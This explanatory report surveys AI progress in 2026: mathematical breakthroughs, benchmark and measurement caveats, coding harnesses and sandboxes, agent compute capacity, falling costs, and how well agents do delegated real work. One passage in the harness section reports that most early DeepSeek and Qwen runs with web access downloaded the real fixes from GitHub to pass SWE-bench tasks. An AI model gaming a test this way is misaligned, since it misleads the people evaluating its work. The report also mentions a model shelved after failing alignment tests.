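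The same law also requires some disclosure. A company's registration statement must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed one. A figure in such a filing deserves somewhat more trust than the same figure in a blog post. McCandlish did not mention securities law among his reasons for the redactions.

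### Why product launches are a poor guide

Companies choose their own version numbers, which follow no common scale. The base models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.90. Loss then fell to about 0.82 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the version number rose by only 0.4.

The number of launches is no better a measure of progress. A company whose models gain 12 points a year on an index can release one model that is 12 points better or four that each improve on the last by 3 points. Its progress is the same either way. Anthropic released models more often in 2026 than before, but the interval between its wholly new flagship models changed little. Some of the additional releases were updates, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

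Launch dates also don't show how long a company has already been using a model internally. Brinsa explains that METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models on its timeline by the day most employees could use them. An unreleased model can help build its successor for months while the public still has the previous model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that companies can also run a model with far more computation than customers can afford. Even after a launch, customers may not see what the model can do for its developer.

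### Which difficulties do experts share?

Unfamiliar units cause some of the confusion. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast refers to index points gained per year, so it does not mean the newest model is twice as capable as the last.

Charts can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16. An ordinary chart shows each rise as larger than the last, so progress seems to be speeding up even though the doubling time never changes. A logarithmic chart shows the same figures as a straight line, which would bend upwards only if the doubling time became shorter. Newcomers can easily see explosive growth in the first chart and modest growth in the second.

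A newcomer may also not know to ask about test conditions. A change in set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the same puzzle games from 62.7% to 99.9%.

An explanation can clear up these problems, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI progress professionally, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Naam, who argues that the best-known charts exaggerate what AI can do in real work, used little Anthropic data because the company had released less detailed figures than OpenAI. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November update that measurement is also becoming harder for specialists as models improve.

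### Proofs that anyone can check

Formal mathematical proofs are among the few results that outsiders can verify without the company's help. Each step is written in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program checks that it follows from the axioms or earlier steps. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and shows that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). The checker accepts the proof only if the rules of arithmetic justify that equation.

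Anyone with the file for a formal proof can run the checker, so readers don't have to trust whoever found the proof. Several of the famous results that AI produced in 2026 come with such files. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the announced theorem and that the proof adds no assumptions, but this is much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

A formal proof shows that a theorem is true, but outsiders can't judge from the proof alone how good the model that produced it is. The proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much the successful attempt cost, or how much people helped.

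### Reading one announcement

According to KSL's summary of METR's findings, Anthropic is "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". Taken literally, this would mean that the acceleration had doubled. METR found that the speed had doubled, which the article itself reports correctly.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who measured it? | METR did the analysis with scores that Anthropic supplied. It did not try the unreleased models itself. |
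| Which model? | No single one. METR compared how quickly scores rose across many Anthropic models, including unreleased ones. |
| What success rate? | None. The index combines results from many tests, so it does not correspond to one success rate. |
| What budget? | The summary gives none. If newer models used more computation per task, extra spending could explain part of the rise. |
| Compared with what? | Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025. |
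| What did Anthropic withhold? | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. |

Brinsa points out that the 95% confidence interval around METR's benchmark estimate covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. A more accurate summary would be that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the 19 months before October 2025, according to METR's analysis of company data that the public mostly cannot see.

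## What can the newest models do, and was it predictable?

In 2026, AI models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, some with only a few hours of computing. They also explained an old mystery in cryptography and found many faults in widely used software. Models had been improving for years, so further progress was expected, but hardly anyone predicted these particular results, and even specialists in these fields were surprised.

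### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong user djbinder (2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems in about six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous one-year record was four. Because AI companies did not choose the list, the count is more informative than a company's own selection of successes.

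djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the suspicion some people had that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, since a computer can search for those.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 math problems, all from one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says that people chose the problems and wrote the instructions, and that the model mostly worked from a single prompt.

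A solution took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model solved only 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for every problem solved. OpenAI has not published which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. That list would help outsiders work out what is still hard for AI.

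Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, while the Hindustan Times counted 127 problems, or 34%. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in mathematics at this level.

The most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came on 20 November, and a person contributed more to it. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a standard estimate. One of OpenAI's October papers had already limited the error to roughly *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis lowers this to roughly *x*^(1/2). For the about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes below 10¹⁶, the October limit allows an error of around 10¹⁴, a third of the total, while the new one allows around 10⁸.

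Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof together with internal Claude models. According to his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to apply them. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps and, in his words, "far outpaced" him near the end. They also wrote the proof in Lean, and members of the Lean community verified it.

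### The proof that VP ≠ VNP

Another theorem from November needs only school algebra to state. If a matrix has the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger square matrices, both use every product that takes one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion such products.

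Gaussian elimination finds the determinant without calculating them all. It subtracts multiples of one row from another until every entry below the diagonal is zero, then multiplies the diagonal entries together. This works because the subtractions don't change the determinant, and it takes fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions for a 13 × 13 matrix.

They change the permanent. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant −2 and permanent 10. Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has changed from 10 to −2.

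In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no efficient way to compute the permanent. VP is roughly the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. If the permanent were in VP, the two classes would be the same.

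Anthropic released a proof on 23 November that they differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the exact result. For an *n* × *n* matrix, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3)),

where *c* is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The power of *n* on the right keeps growing, so it eventually passes 3, 100 or any other fixed number. It grows very slowly, though. If *c* were 1, it would reach 3 at *n* = 2²⁷, or about 134 million, and 10 only at *n* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

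OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this proof is slightly weaker because it has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2ⁿ operations, so a vast gap remains between what the theorems require and what anyone can achieve.

Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases. It settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other by diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Fortnow notes that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, although a major research programme had hoped to use it to separate the permanent from the determinant. The model therefore took a different approach from the one people had planned.

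Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with writing the 70-page paper, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Lean and a second, independently written checker accepted the proof. No human mathematician had checked it when Anthropic released it.

The theorem does not settle P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. VP and VNP concern only calculations built from addition and multiplication. Ordinary programs can also work with the individual digits of a number, so they might have shortcuts that the theorem does not cover. Fortnow still considers P versus NP far out of reach for both people and AI.

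### Two algorithms that were thought impossible

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. A simple method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* places. Many researchers assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

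*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, an October 2026 paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refutes both assumptions. It lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who specialize in such algorithms, then worked through it in detail, simplifying and strengthening it.

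The speedup is tiny. For a million numbers, *n*² is only about 1% larger than *n*^1.9992, and the extra work in a complicated algorithm could easily outweigh that difference. The result matters mainly because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster algorithms. Those arguments no longer hold, though the problems may still be hard.

Most of the theoretical results from that autumn are similarly far from practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct application for any of OpenAI's October results but expected some to come once people understood the new ideas.

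### The origin of the NIST curve seeds

Much of the web relies on a few elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Computers use these equations to create digital signatures and agree on secret keys. Cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that each curve comes from a seed, a starting number that a scrambling function turns into some of the curve's parameters. Nobody can easily choose a curve first and work backwards to its seed.

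The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people were suspicious because the agency could have tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people spent years trying possible phrases.

Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had worked out in under half an hour where the ECDSA curve seeds came from, after others had looked in the wrong place. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. This leaves much less room for deliberate selection of the seeds, which makes a hidden weakness much less plausible.

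People had identified the puzzle and collected the historical clues, and Valsorda had announced a bounty for the solution three years earlier. He reproduced Claude's result, which is easy to check by comparing the generator's output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a match by chance is practically impossible.

Researchers have also looked for weaknesses in cryptography directly. Simon Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for one such project with Claude Mythos Preview, and that its staff told the model not to look for easy findings. In December, US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Eight large technology companies issued another. The companies and the government urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand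 attacks by quantum computers.

### Cybersecurity

Now that GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, records of real software vulnerabilities are a useful, if rougher, measure of what AI can do. They also reflect how people use it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the number of vulnerabilities people disclosed in 2026 with the numbers from earlier years.

AI's share of the increase varies greatly. AI is credited in most of the additional reports for cURL and OpenSSL, two free programs that much of the internet depends on, but in only a small share of those for Firefox, Microsoft's products and the large general databases. The true share may be higher, since people who use AI to find a flaw do not always mention it. A person usually decides where to look, and the maintainers of projects such as cURL review a report before they publish it as a vulnerability.

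The most severe categories of vulnerabilities generally grew more slowly than the others. Lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than lists of all known ones. By August, AI had apparently done more to help people find vulnerabilities than to increase successful attacks. This is weak evidence about the strongest models, because the figures predate GPT-6 Astra and companies restrict who can use their best models for such work.

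### What specialists expected

Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning still failed at simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers. He thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in one of his papers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he had not imagined AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still believes that P versus NP needs techniques it will not find on its own.

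Results on matrix multiplication surprised specialists twice. The school method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, and since the 1960s researchers had gradually lowered the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, so doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, expected either a further improvement or a long pause, which would make him suspect that 2.25 was the best possible exponent.

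On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is greater than 2. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that a proof of this had never occurred to him. In a blog post on 25 November, Aaronson says he never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Forecasters did no better with the Riemann hypothesis. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that a week before the proof they still expected a solution around 2035. By then OpenAI's paper on the same problem had been public for more than a month.

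### The debate about emergent abilities

Researchers had been arguing about sudden new abilities since 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed to add three-digit numbers, but the success rate rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

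Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring rule. An exact-match rule gives a sum with one wrong digit the same zero as nonsense. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. They found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

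Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*²⁰.

| Success on each step | Average number of correct steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 85% | 17 | 4% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises steadily, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. In the last column, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% takes the model from almost certain failure to success more than a third of the time. Both columns describe the same improvement, but the last one matters for mathematics because a proof with only 16 of its 20 steps correct is invalid.

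Smooth improvement can make an ability easier to forecast if testers look for rare successes. A model with a 1% success rate will probably solve the task at least once in 100 attempts, and a developer could track that rate from one model to the next. This requires a known task and a way to check the answer. Nobody knows how many steps the proof of an unsolved problem needs. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 20-step proof 12% of the time but a 60-step proof only 0.2% of the time, so even a good estimate of the model's general skill would be little help in predicting when it will solve a given problem.

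### Did the new abilities come at particular loss levels?

Loss is much easier to forecast than a particular ability because it is an average over a huge number of predictions. Better-than-expected results on some tokens and worse-than-expected results on others largely cancel out, so developers can fit a curve to small training runs and estimate the loss of a large one. A particular ability may depend on a few tokens that barely affect the average.

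Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, links models' abilities to their level of loss. In his account for OpenAI, models became able to converse fluently at a loss of about 0.99 and to do useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at these levels.

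He expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. At the pace METR measured for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. Developers can use this kind of forecast to estimate when they will need new safety tests, but not to decide what to test for.

Mowshowitz objects that the pattern may be only a correlation, because everything about the models was improving over the same period. OpenAI also changed its post-training and the amount of computation its models could use on a problem. Any of these changes could have contributed to the mathematical results, and a single switch from one model to another isn't enough to separate their effects.

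Pachocki argues that lower loss gives a model hidden abilities, which later training and good instructions bring out. This is consistent with the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3, which showed that loss alone does not determine what a finished model can do. A loss of 0.76 could therefore be necessary for research mathematics without being enough.

OpenAI could test for a threshold by taking base models with losses of, say, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.76, giving them the same post-training, and running them on the same open problems with the same amount of computation. If only the 0.76 model succeeded, the case for a threshold would be much stronger.

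## What makes a deployed system more powerful than its model alone?

A model on its own only produces output such as text, however low its loss. It can write a command to delete a file, but another program has to run the command. The power of a deployed system, meaning what it can bring about, depends on the model and on the system's tools, memory, permissions, speed, price and number of users. A company can change most of these without retraining the model. It can also release a system that does less than its model could, as the leading companies often did in 2026.

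### One coding task, step by step

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that turns a model into an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains OpenAI's Codex harness using a small task in which a user wants to add an architecture diagram (a sketch of how a program's parts fit together) to the project's README file.

1. Codex puts together a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of tools, the folders in which the agent may change files, rules about when to ask the user for permission, and finally the user's request.
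2. The model outputs a tool call instead of an answer. Here it is the command `cat README.md`, which displays the file.
3. Codex runs the command, adds the call and the file's text to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model.
4. The model outputs more commands, for example to read the code and write the diagram. Codex runs each one and adds the result. If a command fails, the error message goes into the prompt too, so the next attempt can correct the mistake.
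5. When the model outputs an ordinary message to say that the diagram is ready, the loop stops. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again.

The model's parameters don't change during the job, so it can only use earlier steps if the harness includes them in each new prompt. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the last prompt has 200,000 tokens, but all the prompts together have about 10 million. Codex avoids most of the repeated computation by caching, or storing, the results for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed. Inc. Russia reports that agents on OpenRouter process about five times as many tokens as people do, but that more than 85% of the agents' tokens are cached text. Token counts therefore greatly overstate how much new work agents do.

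A model can also handle only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Details left out of this version can be lost unless the agent looks them up again.

Permissions matter as much as memory. An agent that has to ask before every command can work only as fast as its user answers. Codex runs its own commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections they can reach. Tools the user adds from elsewhere run outside this sandbox and need their own protections, so each new tool can increase both what the system can do and the damage a mistake can cause.

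### Does a better harness make a better agent?

Companies put much of their engineering effort into harnesses, and several studies have measured the effect. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. They also repeated runs unchanged, because an agent's results vary by chance. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks three of the models solved, averaged where there was more than one run.

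| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |

Changing the model made a far bigger difference than changing the harness. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about 14 percentage points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode on the easier tasks, apparently because OpenCode did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in three harness settings.

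An agent still needs a harness. Even mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the three, gives the model a command line and runs the loop, and the model could not have changed any code without them. But once a capable model has both, further engineering of the harness seems to add little to its success on this kind of task.

Tools can also raise a score for the wrong reason. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the real fix from GitHub, the site where the projects publish their code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

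A harness matters more when the model has little room for context. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with a harness that kept the full conversation, and 72 with one that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled.

Harnesses can affect cost much more than success. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that tokens per solved task differed up to 40-fold between harnesses, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. In an analysis of 18 models, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that, in the strongest cases, a specialised harness could achieve the same accuracy about 100 times more cheaply. Most of those harnesses were built for one benchmark, so the saving may not carry over to other work.

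An agent's success also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six limits on computing resources, and the success rate rose as the limits loosened, mainly because fewer runs crashed. But more resources can't make up for poor judgement. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a task that allowed a limited number of queries. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automated script that never printed the answers.

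### How many copies can run at once?

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Some products make the copies work together. Google is previewing a feature called /swarm, which takes one instruction and has several agents plan, build and check different parts of a project, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available*. If 8 hours of a 10-hour job can be divided evenly among eight agents, the job takes 3 hours, though together the agents use at least as many tokens as one agent would.

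A rough calculation shows how many agents a large company could run. Every number in it is an illustrative assumption.

- A model with 200 billion active parameters needs 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
- One million chips that each do 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second do 3 × 10²⁰ together.
- Dividing the second number by the first gives 750 million tokens a second.
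- At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough for 15 million agents.

Fifty tokens a second is roughly 2,000 words a minute, far faster than anyone types. In this calculation, the same chips could instead run 5 million agents at three times the speed. A million chips is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips.

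The weakest assumption is that arithmetic limits the number of agents. For every new token, the chips also have to fetch the model's parameters and the stored results for the agent's context from memory, which can take longer than the calculation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that about 3.4 million of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on context length. At 50 tokens a second per agent, that would be enough for 10 million to 400 million agents.

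The simple calculation can be far from measured results. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a set speed. The test used the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, which has 49 billion active parameters. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300, a Blackwell chip, and 1.4 for the older H200. With the assumptions above, the formula gives about 17 agents per chip for this model even at 180 tokens a second, the fastest speed in the test, so the H200 fell far short of it. The H200 may have been at a disadvantage, because NVIDIA had tuned the set-up for its newer chip while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200.

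Newer chips have removed part of this bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the modelled capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. When Epoch AI checked its model with Kimi K3, GB300 chips delivered only about half the predicted output, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

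Fifteen million copies are also less useful than one might expect, because they have the same parameters and so tend to share the same weaknesses. If one copy fails at a task every time, all the others will too.

### The falling price of ability

According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

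Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because each GPT-5.2 token cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Besides using fewer tokens, developers also cut costs by training small models to match older large ones, writing more efficient software for running models, and buying better chips.

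Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on tests than on other tasks. Epoch AI notes that such models seem more brittle.

The best model on sale does not get cheaper in the same way. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra costs $50. Google doubled its price for Gemini 4 Carbon from $10 to $20 on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended. Ordinary users usually get a new ability at a low price later, through a cheaper model. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores close to GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and costs $4 per million output tokens. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap in cybersecurity is six to seven months.

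Many people don't need the strongest model. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports that Google recommends Gemini 4 Argon, a less advanced model than Carbon, for ordinary tasks and most software engineering.

A deployed system's total effect also grows with its number of users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If an update saved each of them five minutes a week, it would save 100 million hours a week. The harm from rare faults grows in the same way. If each user had one conversation a week and one conversation in a million caused serious harm, there would be 1,200 such cases a week.

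### What holds a deployed system below its model

Some limits come from safeguards. Claude Fable, for example, has extra safeguards that Claude Mythos, the restricted form of the same model, does not. Published scores may not reflect these limits. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* explains that Google ran the test without the model's usual safeguards. Customers will not get that performance when the safeguards block their requests.

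Shortages of computing power also limit deployed systems. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has lowered its customers' usage quotas at peak hours to manage demand. In May 2026, Second Thoughts counted at least three times when Anthropic had accidentally made Claude Code worse while trying to free up computing capacity. One of these faults lasted more than a month.

A company may also give a new model to a few users first. On 28 October 2026 Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cybersecurity specialists, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Google planned to add trusted partners while it assessed its protections against misuse. In November it opened the model to paying customers. The first users had a few weeks to find and repair flaws before most other people could use the model to look for them.

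Governments can impose restrictions too. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Until Anthropic restored them on 1 July, its customers had weaker systems, even though the models themselves had not changed.

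Sometimes a company holds a model back because of how it behaves. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

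### The gap between internal and public models

Because of such delays, what customers can do with the AI they can buy differs from what developers can do with models they have not released. Many of the mathematical results of autumn 2026, for example, came from internal models that nobody outside the companies could use.

The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so if a company's internal models are three months ahead of its products, they might score 3.5 points higher. This assumes that internal models follow the public trend, which outsiders usually cannot check. The difference could be larger on a particular task if the company also removes the safeguards or runs the model with more computation.

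An internal model may also be far from ready for customers, because it costs too much to run or because it failed its safety tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. A business deciding which jobs to give AI this month should therefore test the systems on sale. Knowledge of the internal models is needed to judge how quickly AI research is moving, or how much a thief could gain by stealing a model.

Public products can even make a company's technology seem to be getting worse when it is not. A comparison of the models on sale on 20 June 2026 would have left out Anthropic's two most advanced models, so the company's technology would have appeared worse than it had at the start of the month.

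## How well do deployed systems do real work?

AI agents now complete many of the well-defined tasks professionals give them, but they rarely finish longer or more open-ended work to a professional standard on their own. The most direct evidence comes from one company's records of delegated work and from tests in which people grade an agent's output as they would a colleague's. In both, agents do less well than their benchmark scores suggest. An agent's usefulness also depends on how much effort it takes to check its work.

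### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated

In its November 2026 update, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

How well deployed systems perform depends even more on the kind of work than on its length. The 72% and 29% in this table come from the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the other figures come from OpenAI.

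| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference | 25% |

A likely reason for the difference is that monitoring mostly means noticing a fault and reporting it, while inference code has to run fast and fit into a large existing system.

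Real work has no answer key, so OpenAI had to estimate these rates. It used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of past tasks and left out those whose outcome was uncertain, according to its September report. If, for example, 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The November comparison used an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

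OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference code, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of these tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even though the agents had not improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, so the trend could understate the improvement as well as overstate it.

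Agents also achieve more with a little supervision. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the total number of successes was more than twice the number agents achieved alone.

OpenAI's researchers value these agents despite how often they fail. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-level engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). But they also complained of low-quality output that needs close review. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix.

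### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' data to argue that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published the same kind of data as OpenAI, but only for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

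Naam compares this with predictions based on benchmarks. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's time horizons, using the rule that every five points doubles the horizon. The predicted horizon is about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-world figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its real-world figure. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied.

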